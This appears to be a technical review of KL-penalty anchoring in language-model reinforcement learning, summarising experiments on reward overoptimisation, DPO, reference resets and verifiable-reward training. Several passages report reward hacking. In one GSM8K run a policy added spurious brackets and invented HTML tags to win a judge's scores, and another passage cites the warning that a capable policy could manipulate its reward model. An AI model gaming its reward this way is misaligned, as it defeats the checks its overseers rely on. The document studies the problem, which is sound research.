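For quality to improve, the model has to be better at judging responses than at producing them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition precisely. The model writes several responses to a prompt and picks the one it judges best. It has a generation–verification gap if its picks are better on average than a single response, which only requires choosing better than chance among its own outputs. The paper tested this on short fiction with two open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters,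 using the stronger GPT-5.2 as the standard of quality. Both models' picks beat their single attempts more than half the time, even with only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

With two responses, the gap is the average difference in quality between them multiplied by the judge's accuracy minus 0.5, where accuracy is calculated by weighting each pair by its difference in quality. If the responses differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge is right 70% of the time, picking the winner raises average quality by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. Motwani and colleagues show that whenever this gap is positive, a small enough KL-penalised step toward the judge's preferences improves the policy.

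Both quantities can shrink to almost nothing. Even a perfect judge doesn't help much if the responses hardly differ. On a problem with a success rate of p, the gap is p(1 − p), which is about one in a million for the problem the model solves once in a million attempts. The judge's advantage can also disappear as the policy changes. In Motwani and colleagues' method, the judge is a frozen copy of the initial model, so it may no longer rank the new policy's responses well. When they trained on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around 100 steps and then fell. Resetting the reference after that point would compound the judge's errors.

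A positive gap also doesn't guarantee a large gain under an anchor. Motwani and colleagues' full method trains the 4-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, and the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction benchmark. When they added a KL penalty, the trained model won only 50.5%, which is almost no improvement.

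## Experiments with imperfect reward models

When the reward is only a proxy, moving further from the initial model can make a policy worse, so an anchor that limits movement may improve the result instead of capping it. Researchers test this without paying for human labels by using a setup like that of Aouad and colleagues, in which a large reward model supplies both the proxy's training labels and the gold reward.

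### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies using either best-of-N selection or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Only one set of runs used a KL penalty.

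With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold reward as a function of d = √KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from the initial model. For best-of-N the curve was d(a − b·d). For reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(a − b · log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. A larger b makes the curve bend downward sooner. In the reinforcement learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller b, while the same a worked for all of them.

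Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the initial model, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there. Alternatives without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

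### Finding the peak

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is a − b − b · log d. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gold reward peaks at

d* = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gain is b · d*. If u is the policy's distance as a fraction of d*, the share of the peak gain that it achieves is u(1 − log u). Neither constant appears in this expression, so the same table applies to any proxy that follows the formula.

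| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 68% |
| One quarter | 85% |
| Equal | 100% |
| 4 times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |
| 10 times | −48% |

An anchor that stops the policy at a quarter of the peak KL loses 15% of the real gain available at the peak. One that lets it reach four times the peak KL loses 39%, and beyond 7.4 times, the policy is worse than the starting policy. The √K ceiling has no such downturn because it bounds the best possible policy, not one that optimizes a faulty proxy. Overshooting the peak by a given factor loses more of the gain than undershooting by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies has some reason to choose a tighter anchor.

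The peak's position is very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. If a/b is 3, the peak comes at about 55 nats. Reducing b by 10% moves it to about 106 nats. A KL budget that suits one reward model may therefore be far too tight or too loose for another. Policy size seemed to affect the peak's position less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

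More preference data also improved the results, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues later gave one, the √log M law.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what might happen if a developer retrained the proxy on fresh comparisons during training. Suppose there are k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and that a and b stay the same. Adding up the gains gives

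R(d) = d(a − b · log d + b · log k).

The peak moves out to k times its former distance, and the peak gain is k times as large. If the developer retrained the proxy four times but still held the policy at the old peak, the policy would get only about 60% of the available gain, so an anchor that was harmless with one proxy would now be a cap. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once k was large enough.

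### Is a KL penalty more than early stopping?

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several values of the KL penalty coefficient β. A stronger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, but it made no measurable difference to the reward-KL frontier, which is the highest gold reward reached at each divergence. It did raise the proxy reward at each divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened.

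On this evidence, a KL penalty has the same effect on gold reward as ending the run early. The penalty can still be useful, because a developer without a gold model can't tell when gold reward has peaked. But it doesn't make the proxy more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward instead.

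Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. Their runs at β = 0 therefore already had a moving anchor, and the experiment tested the effect of adding a fixed one. They reported that PPO's built-in limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they didn't know why.

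Better feedback can increase the reward a model reaches at a given KL divergence, even when β and the reference model stay the same. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, collecting new preference labels at every step. They kept β at 0.1 and changed how they generated the pairs of responses for labelling. Sampling both responses from the current policy gave a final gold reward of −4.96 at a KL divergence of 21.5. Their alternative, which drew half the pairs from two altered versions of the policy, one pushed further from the reference model and one pulled back toward it, reached −4.88 at a divergence of 15.4.

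### The same pattern in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

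As the anchor loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with loose anchors peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall in win rate than for the logarithmic term in the formula.

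Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to DPO's loss, which many different policies can minimize. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether the policy splits its probability between them or puts nearly all of it on C, which nobody rated. The reference model enters the loss only through the rated responses, so β does little to keep the probabilities of unrated responses close to the reference model's.

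A tighter anchor also didn't ensure that the changes it allowed improved quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length predicted the change in its probability better under small KL budgets than under large ones. They suggest that a model that can change only a little relies more on simple features.

### Moving the reference during summarisation

Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets on the same summarisation task, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, and reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored higher than the reference summary.

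| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets added 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B, which already had the highest score. Pythia 1B trained with resets beat Pythia 2.8B trained against a fixed reference.

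A smaller β also lets the policy move further, but on Pythia 1B no fixed value of β matched resets. Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference, which gives each round the same ideal policy as resets do. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. Resets gave a higher gold reward than a lower β did, although the proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps.

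Ackermann and colleagues combined the resets with a strong penalty. For Pythia 1B, they searched values of β between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets, and between 0.03 and 0.08 without them. Each round therefore kept the policy close to its latest reference, and they attribute the benefit of resets to this. A schedule that only lowers β doesn't keep the policy near the good region it found in the previous round.

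Resets changed DPO's win rate by less than two points in either direction at all four sizes. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets help by steering the policy away from errors in a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't have.

An anchor can also be too loose to help. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B on this task with β = 0.01. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, and the final win rate was 21.0%, compared with 15.7% before reinforcement learning. As the policy drifted, the proxy's accuracy in comparing its responses dropped toward 50%, which is chance level. The 62.2% that Ackermann and colleagues reached with a tighter penalty comes from a separate set of runs. The gap is therefore not a controlled measurement of β's effect, though it is very large.

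Ono and colleagues then kept β at 0.01 and gave less weight to responses that a small change to the reward model would flip from above average to below average, or the reverse. The win rate rose to 60.0%. This correction allowed a looser anchor, but training still needed one, because at β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without the correction.

### When a penalty helps and when it costs

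Ackermann and colleagues also compared training with and without a KL penalty on two other tasks. For AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, they trained reward models on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. The scores are win rates against reference responses, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the scores are the percentage of test problems answered correctly. They rewarded correctness in two ways, with a rule that matched responses to the known answer or with grades from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

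| Task and source of reward | Qwen model | Before | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
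| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

On AlpacaFarm the penalty helped at every size. Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping in all these runs, with or without a penalty, and chose the stopping point by the win rate on training prompts. The penalised policies still ended up better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a penalty only stops training early. Here it seems to have steered training towards better policies as well as limiting how far training went. The training algorithms, models and tasks all differ from those of Gao and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

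On GSM8K, the anchor's effect changed with the reward. With the rule as the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points, well outside the variation between its three training runs (standard deviations of about 1 point or less). The larger model's score fell by only half a point, in a single run.

Ackermann and colleagues took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it for mathematics, so a better choice might have reduced the loss. The loss may also reflect slower learning more than a lower ceiling. A correct answer earned up to 2 points of reward. If one answer earned 2 points more than another, the ideal anchored policy at β = 0.05 would multiply its odds over the other by e^40, so in theory the anchor imposes no meaningful cap.

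With the model as judge, the unpenalised 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The judge gave high scores to wrong responses even though it was given the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues saw the smaller policy add excessive brackets and invent HTML tags, which earned high scores from the judge. The penalty kept the larger model's accuracy at 55.5%. For the smaller model, the penalty's 3.5-point advantage is within the spread between runs. Even with the penalty, both models did much worse than those trained with the rule, so the penalty recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the bad reward.

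### Gradient regularisation as an alternative

A developer may be able to protect a policy from a faulty reward without tying it to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which favours policies whose reward doesn't change sharply when the weights change slightly. In simplified form, training maximises

average proxy reward − γ · (length of its gradient)²,

where the gradient says how quickly the average reward changes as the weights change, and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The reference model doesn't appear in this objective.

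Similar responses should usually have similar true quality, so if the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error, while a broad plateau is more trustworthy. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that choose from a continuous range of actions. Language models choose discrete tokens, so for them the evidence is experimental.

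For each update, the program computes the ordinary gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The program uses the difference between the two gradients to find a direction that makes the reward surface flatter, and adds a correction in that direction to the ordinary update. In the mathematics runs, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

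Gradient regularisation without a KL penalty beat the penalty in every row of the table. On AlpacaFarm it reached 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% in order of model size. On GSM8K it reached 56.2% and 75.7% with the rule, and 41.0% and 67.8% with the judge. It also beat unpenalised training in every case, so it avoided the lower scores that the penalty caused when the reward was sound, and it protected better than the penalty against flawed rewards.

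Gradient regularisation helped with rule-based rewards for a different reason. On GSM8K, where formatting could earn up to 3 points and a correct answer only 2, the unregularised policy concentrated on the easier formatting points. On MATH, a set of harder problems, ordinary GRPO without a penalty raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 54.8%, and gradient regularisation raised it to 57.6%. On the hardest fifth of the problems, the unregularised model improved from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. The regularised model reached 16.2%. An unanchored policy can lose some of its gains on hard problems even when the answers are checkable, but these runs don't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the loss.

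Gradient regularisation doesn't always do best. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the AlpacaFarm experiment at 1.5 billion parameters with two further reward models. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty both times, but resets beat gradient regularisation with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 40.2%. In a side experiment on summarisation with Pythia 1B, gradient regularisation reached 58.4% at best, below the main experiment's 62.2% for a fixed reference and 78.1% for resets. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that gradient regularisation could lead a policy to a plateau where the proxy is consistently wrong.

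In a self-improvement loop, this result means a developer could get better protection from reward errors than a penalty provides, without pulling the model toward the initial model's weaknesses. The drawback is that nothing would pull it toward the initial model's dispositions either.

### Gold rewards that are themselves models

In most of these experiments, the gold reward comes from another model. Gao and colleagues point out that their design captures the gap between the proxy and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so a policy that learned to exploit its biases would have counted as an improvement. The GSM8K runs with a model as judge don't have this weakness, because their final score comes from the known answers. They are the clearest evidence here that an anchor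 can prevent a real loss of capability, although the dramatic result comes from one run of one small model.

None of the policies had more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models might need less anchoring, since the smallest ones over-optimised soonest in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. But they might instead need more. Gao and colleagues caution that a sufficiently capable policy could actively manipulate its reward model, and that their curves might then no longer hold.

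The experiments also trained each policy on one kind of task and tested it on the same kind. A penalty that lowered the arithmetic score by 8 points may also have preserved other skills or kept an unwanted disposition from growing, but neither effect would have changed the reported scores.

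## Experiments that remove the anchor when answers can be checked

When rules check the answers, there is no reward model for the policy to exploit, which removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty. Researchers can then measure the penalty's effect on gains by training the same model twice and changing only the penalty's weight, β. In most of these comparisons, the penalty reduces the gain in mathematics by anywhere from almost nothing to about half. But some runs without the penalty declined or collapsed, and in the most detailed comparison, removing it also lowered the model's factual accuracy.

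### Better mathematics, worse factual accuracy

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH problems for 700 steps. A correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. They used three algorithms: GRPO, DAPO (a variant that skips problems where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong) and GSPO (a variant that clips updates for whole responses instead of single tokens). They ran each algorithm three ways: with no penalty, with an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.04, and with a "skewed" penalty they designed.

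The MATH scores below are pass@4, so a problem counts as solved if any of four answers is correct. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The SelfAware questions used here are all unanswerable, and the score is the share that the model answers with some form of "I don't know." Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, where confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

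| Model and GRPO version | MATH | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.372 | 0.102 |
| 3B, no penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.249 | 0.210 |
| 3B, KL penalty | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.125 |
| 3B, skewed penalty | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.355 | 0.132 |
| 7B, before training | 0.498 | 0.564 | 0.512 | 0.089 |
| 7B, no penalty | 0.724 | 0.412 | 0.353 | 0.145 |
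| 7B, KL penalty | 0.602 | 0.576 | 0.491 | 0.095 |
| 7B, skewed penalty | 0.699 | 0.557 | 0.495 | 0.086 |

DAPO and GSPO gave the same pattern. Across the three algorithms and two model sizes, the ordinary penalty eliminated 36% to 54% of the MATH gain. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points without the penalty but stayed within about 2 points of the starting level with it.

These effects are large, but they don't establish a cap. As in the GSM8K runs, the theoretical limit is too loose to matter (here a factor of e^50 on the odds of a correct answer). It is more likely that the anchor slowed learning, and a comparison that stops at 700 steps can't rule that out. Li and colleagues also give a single score for each configuration, with no measure of variation between runs.

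To find the source of the factual damage, the researchers ran GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter model using only the above-average responses or only the below-average ones. Without a penalty, using only above-average responses raised MATH to 0.50 but lowered TruthfulQA to 0.379. Using only below-average responses lowered MATH to 0.29 and TruthfulQA to 0.31. With the penalty, the model trained on below-average responses stayed at 0.40 on MATH, almost its starting score, so in that run the anchor preserved mathematical ability too.

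Li and colleagues blame the way GRPO assigns the same credit to every token in a response. A wrong final answer makes even sound reasoning steps and ordinary grammar less likely, while a correct one reinforces any bad steps that did no harm. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model at each token, so it can counteract some of these changes.

### Why rare but correct reasoning is hard to learn

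The penalty's pull on a token depends on r, the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. For the usual penalty, often called reverse KL, the pull is β · log r, plus a constant that has no effect because probabilities must add up to one.

Suppose a new line of reasoning depends on a token that the reference model chooses once in 10,000 times and the policy now chooses half the time. Then r is 5,000 and log r is 8.5. If the reference probability were one in a million, log r would be 13.1. The pull grows without limit as the reference probability falls, whether or not the token leads to a correct answer.

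Li and colleagues' skewed penalty measures the policy's divergence from a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

average of log[π / (α · π + (1 − α) · π_ref)],

where π and π_ref are the two models' probabilities for the token and the average is over the policy's choices. They set α to 0.8. The mixture then always contains at least 80% of the policy's own probability, so the ratio can't exceed 1.25 and the divergence can't exceed log 1.25, or about 0.22 nats per token.

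The table shows the resulting pull before it is multiplied by β, relative to a token whose probability hasn't changed. A positive pull lowers a token's probability, and a negative pull brings it back up.

| Token's probability compared with the reference | Ordinary KL | Skewed, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 times as high | 8.5 | 0.02 |
| 10 times as high | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth as high | −2.3 | −0.5 |
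| One thousandth as high | −6.9 | −4.5 |

The skewed penalty barely opposes making a behaviour more likely, but it still resists nearly eliminating one that the reference model had. GRPO with this penalty came close to keeping both the full MATH gain and the original TruthfulQA score. The 3-billion-parameter model kept 95% of the MATH gain achieved without a penalty and ended 2.4 points below its starting TruthfulQA score. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 89% of the gain and lost less than a point on TruthfulQA.

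Some of the trade-off remains. As α rose from 0 to 0.4 and then 0.8, the smaller model's MATH score rose from 0.510 to 0.562 and 0.600, while its TruthfulQA score fell from 0.480 to 0.472 and 0.465. At α = 0.9 both scores were slightly worse than at 0.8. Li and colleagues chose α using scores on these same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the results. They also kept β at 0.04, so they didn't test whether an ordinary penalty with a smaller β would have done as well.

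An earlier proposal relaxes the penalty wherever the reference model is unsure. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to process the extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. An error there almost always made the final answer wrong.

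The method multiplies the penalty at each token by the reference model's certainty raised to a power. Certainty is 1 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads that probability evenly over the vocabulary. With a power of 10, a certainty of 0.87 reduces the penalty to about a quarter of its normal strength, while a certainty very close to 1 leaves it almost unchanged.

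The modified penalty clearly beat the ordinary one. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of choosing critical tokens correctly kept falling back to its initial level. But Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is very small and that the method does not help when the reference model is confidently wrong.

### A policy pulled back to its reference

A much smaller β can also hold a model back. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The Skywork team first trained this model with β = 0.001, using the original distilled model as the reference. They then continued training from that checkpoint, either with the same penalty or with none.

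With the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero as the policy undid much of its earlier movement away from the reference. Once the policy was close to the reference, its score on AIME24, the 2024 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, stopped improving significantly. The team therefore removed the penalty (β = 0) at every stage for its released models.

The ideal-policy formula doesn't predict this. At β = 0.001, a 1-point reward gap multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000, so the best anchored policy would be far from the reference on any problem that the model solves only sometimes. Something about the training process must have let a tiny penalty outweigh the reward. The reason may be that GRPO-style training gets a reward signal only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, whereas the penalty acts on every response.

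The way the code estimates the divergence may matter as well. Skywork used the estimate common in GRPO, which for each sampled token is

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1.

If the policy samples a token that is 100,000 times more likely under the reference model, this comes to about 100,000. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty on that token is about 100, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1. Such tokens are rare by definition, but they show why a small β doesn't guarantee a weak pull toward the reference model.

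The ablation also compared only two settings, a fixed anchor and no penalty. The policy might have kept improving with the penalty in place if the reference had been reset at the start of the second stage.

### Early gains that fade

Removing the penalty can look better in a short run than in a long one. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images as well as text. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the unpenalised run led for most of training but eventually declined. The penalised run kept improving and did better on general tests of image understanding. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting.

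The model scored 57.8% before training, 64.1% when trained without the penalty and 60.5% when trained with it. These figures seem to be the best score from each run, so the unpenalised model would still have scored higher if each run had been stopped at its peak.

Hong and colleagues then did better than either by weakening the penalty on correct answers to hard problems. If a share d of the responses to a problem are wrong, they multiply β for each correct response by

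1 − exp(e · (d − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. When only one of eight responses is correct, that response bears 29% of the normal penalty. When seven are correct, each bears 91%. MathVista accuracy reached 66.1%. The skewed and critical-token penalties follow a similar principle, since all three loosen the anchor where a useful change is most likely to need room.

A model can forget even when its training problems never change. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem once every sampled response is correct, so the model stops practicing what it has mastered. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by saving the above-average responses from GRPO runs and fine-tuning two fresh copies of the original model on them, one in the original order and the other in shuffled order.

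On competition mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 23.2% accuracy with the original order and 26.0% with the shuffled one. The original order gave lower final accuracy in four of six combinations of model and task. The data were identical, so the order alone caused the difference. The original order produced higher peaks on individual problems, but the model later lost more of those gains.

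To reduce forgetting, Shen and colleagues used replay, which mixes the model's earlier successes into later training. They compared it with KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, the penalties limited gains, and the model still forgot more than it did with replay. On coding, the stronger penalty preserved the share of problems solved within 64 attempts but sharply limited improvement. A KL penalty therefore seems a poor way to prevent this kind of forgetting, because it also holds back improvement.

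Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off in *ARMOR*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO until its AIME24 score peaked, then resumed training from that checkpoint with different penalties. They used the peak checkpoint as the reference, so the penalties did not push the model to undo what it had already learned.

Without a penalty, the AIME24 score fell almost immediately, even though the reward on the training problems kept rising. Checkable answers didn't stop the model from learning habits that worked only on those problems. With penalty weights (β) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the score improved briefly and then collapsed in the same way. At β = 1, it held steady but didn't improve. When the researchers used the original base model as the reference instead, performance quickly got worse.

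Their measurements suggest why no value of β worked. Raising β greatly reduced the ordinary KL divergence but had much less effect on the divergence in the opposite direction, a sign that the policy was still losing solutions the reference model would produce.

Huang, Wu and colleagues replaced the penalty with correct responses from the reference model. For each problem, they added one such response to the group sampled from the current policy and adjusted the training objective to account for the mixture. AIME24 scores then kept rising beyond the point where DAPO had peaked. The added responses still anchor the policy to the reference model, but because they are all correct, they don't pull it toward the reference model's mistakes on those problems.

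*PrAg-PO* (2026), which proposes training on varied prompt templates, also tested a stronger penalty in long training runs. GRPO with β = 0.04 collapsed later than GRPO with a weaker penalty, but its accuracy was substantially lower.

### Cases where the anchor prevented damage

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos. Training collapsed when β, the weight on the anchoring penalty, was 0, but remained stable when it was 0.0001. A penalty that small is far too weak to limit the ideal policy, so it must have helped by stabilising the path of training.

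The evidence for the collapse is a graph of the format reward, which the model earned for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. But Liao and colleagues' best 2-billion-parameter model, which improved from 23.3% to 35.4%, used a simpler prompt with no format reward, so the graph doesn't show that this model needed a penalty. It also doesn't compare the accuracy of the two runs.

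*Where to Look* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning made a model worse. The task was to move through a scene until the view matched a target. A model trained on worked examples succeeded 24.8% of the time. After GRPO, its success rate fell to 15.0% with a tighter anchor (β = 0.05) and to 9.4% with a looser one (β = 0.01), and it also became worse at judging when to stop. The tighter anchor helped because it kept the model closer to its starting point, which was better than anything this training produced.

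### What may separate these results

The size of β accounts for some of the disagreement. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 steps with a penalty weight of β = 0.001, a fortieth of the value in CARE-RFT. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. The penalty reduced the gain by about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

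Han and colleagues repeated the comparison after adding a second reward for concise answers closely tied to the question. This time the model scored slightly higher with the penalty (54.1%) than without it (53.3%). The reversal fits the GSM8K results, where a penalty helped with an imperfect reward and hurt with a rule-based reward, but the difference is again under a point.

Skywork also used a β of 0.001, but its penalty stopped progress. The most obvious difference is that Han and colleagues started training from the reference model, so at first there was no divergence to penalise. Skywork's second stage started from a policy that had already moved away from its fixed reference, so the penalty still applied to that earlier movement. A self-improvement loop with a fixed anchor is in the same position from its second round onward.

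The right choice may therefore vary within a single training run. *KairosVL* (2026), a model that reasons about time series, was trained with two rounds of reinforcement learning. Its developers compared using the anchoring penalty in both rounds, in neither, and in the first only. Removing the penalty for the second round, which trained reasoning, improved both reasoning and performance on new tasks.

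The length of training can affect whether a comparison favours the penalty. Unpenalised models often improve faster, so a short comparison makes the penalty appear to reduce gains substantially. A longer one may show that the gap lasts, as in Skywork's second stage, or that the unpenalised model begins to forget, as in APO.

A long training run without a KL penalty can avoid collapse if something else keeps it stable. Skywork's baseline used no penalty and took only one gradient step on each batch of responses. It reached 69.2% on AIME24 after 2,700 steps. Taking two or four steps per batch made the model's outputs lose variety much faster and lowered its test scores. Skywork's released models were also trained with a reward for variety that switched on when variety fell below a target. In some studies that found a penalty necessary, a different stabiliser may have been enough.

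The KL comparisons in CARE-RFT, ARMOR and the Skywork report use models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they give no evidence that larger models avoid the penalty's reduction in gains. In CARE-RFT, the ordinary KL penalty reduced the MATH gain by a larger fraction in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one with all three algorithms, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

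## Whether the anchor or the initial model itself sets the ceiling

Removing the KL penalty usually let models learn more mathematics in the same number of steps. But a model trained without the penalty still learns only from its own responses, which the initial model largely determines. If this limits the model's gains more than the penalty does, weakening the penalty only helps the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

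### The limit of learning from one's own samples

As β falls to zero, the exp(1/β) limit on how much likelier a response can become grows without bound, so in theory the ceiling disappears. But training can't reward a correct response until the model has produced one. Suppose GRPO samples 16 responses to each problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups contain a correct response. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, only about one group in 62,500 contains one, and no ordinary training run returns to the same problem that often. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that GRPO learns nothing from a group of uniformly wrong responses, so the model learns least from the problems it most needs to extend its abilities.

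The limit isn't absolute, because a model uses the same weights for every problem. Practice on problems it solves 5% of the time might teach it a technique that raises its success rate on a much harder problem from one in a million to one in a hundred. Training on the harder problem could then raise that rate further. It would take experiments to find out how often this happens.

### Falling coverage without a penalty

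*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

In a more controlled test, models were trained on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems with no KL penalty. During training, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The models became more reliable overall but stopped finding solutions to some of the training problems, even in 256 attempts. Since training included no penalty for moving away from the initial model, such a penalty can't have caused this loss.

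Yue and colleagues then added a penalty with β = 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because developers often use the penalty to preserve variety, and here it pulled the trained model toward a base model with wider coverage. One comparison at one value of β doesn't establish that penalties narrow coverage, but it gives no reason to think this penalty protected coverage.

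The choice of algorithm made little difference either. Across six reinforcement learning methods, the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 stayed between 42.6 and 43.9 points on held-out problems of the same kind.

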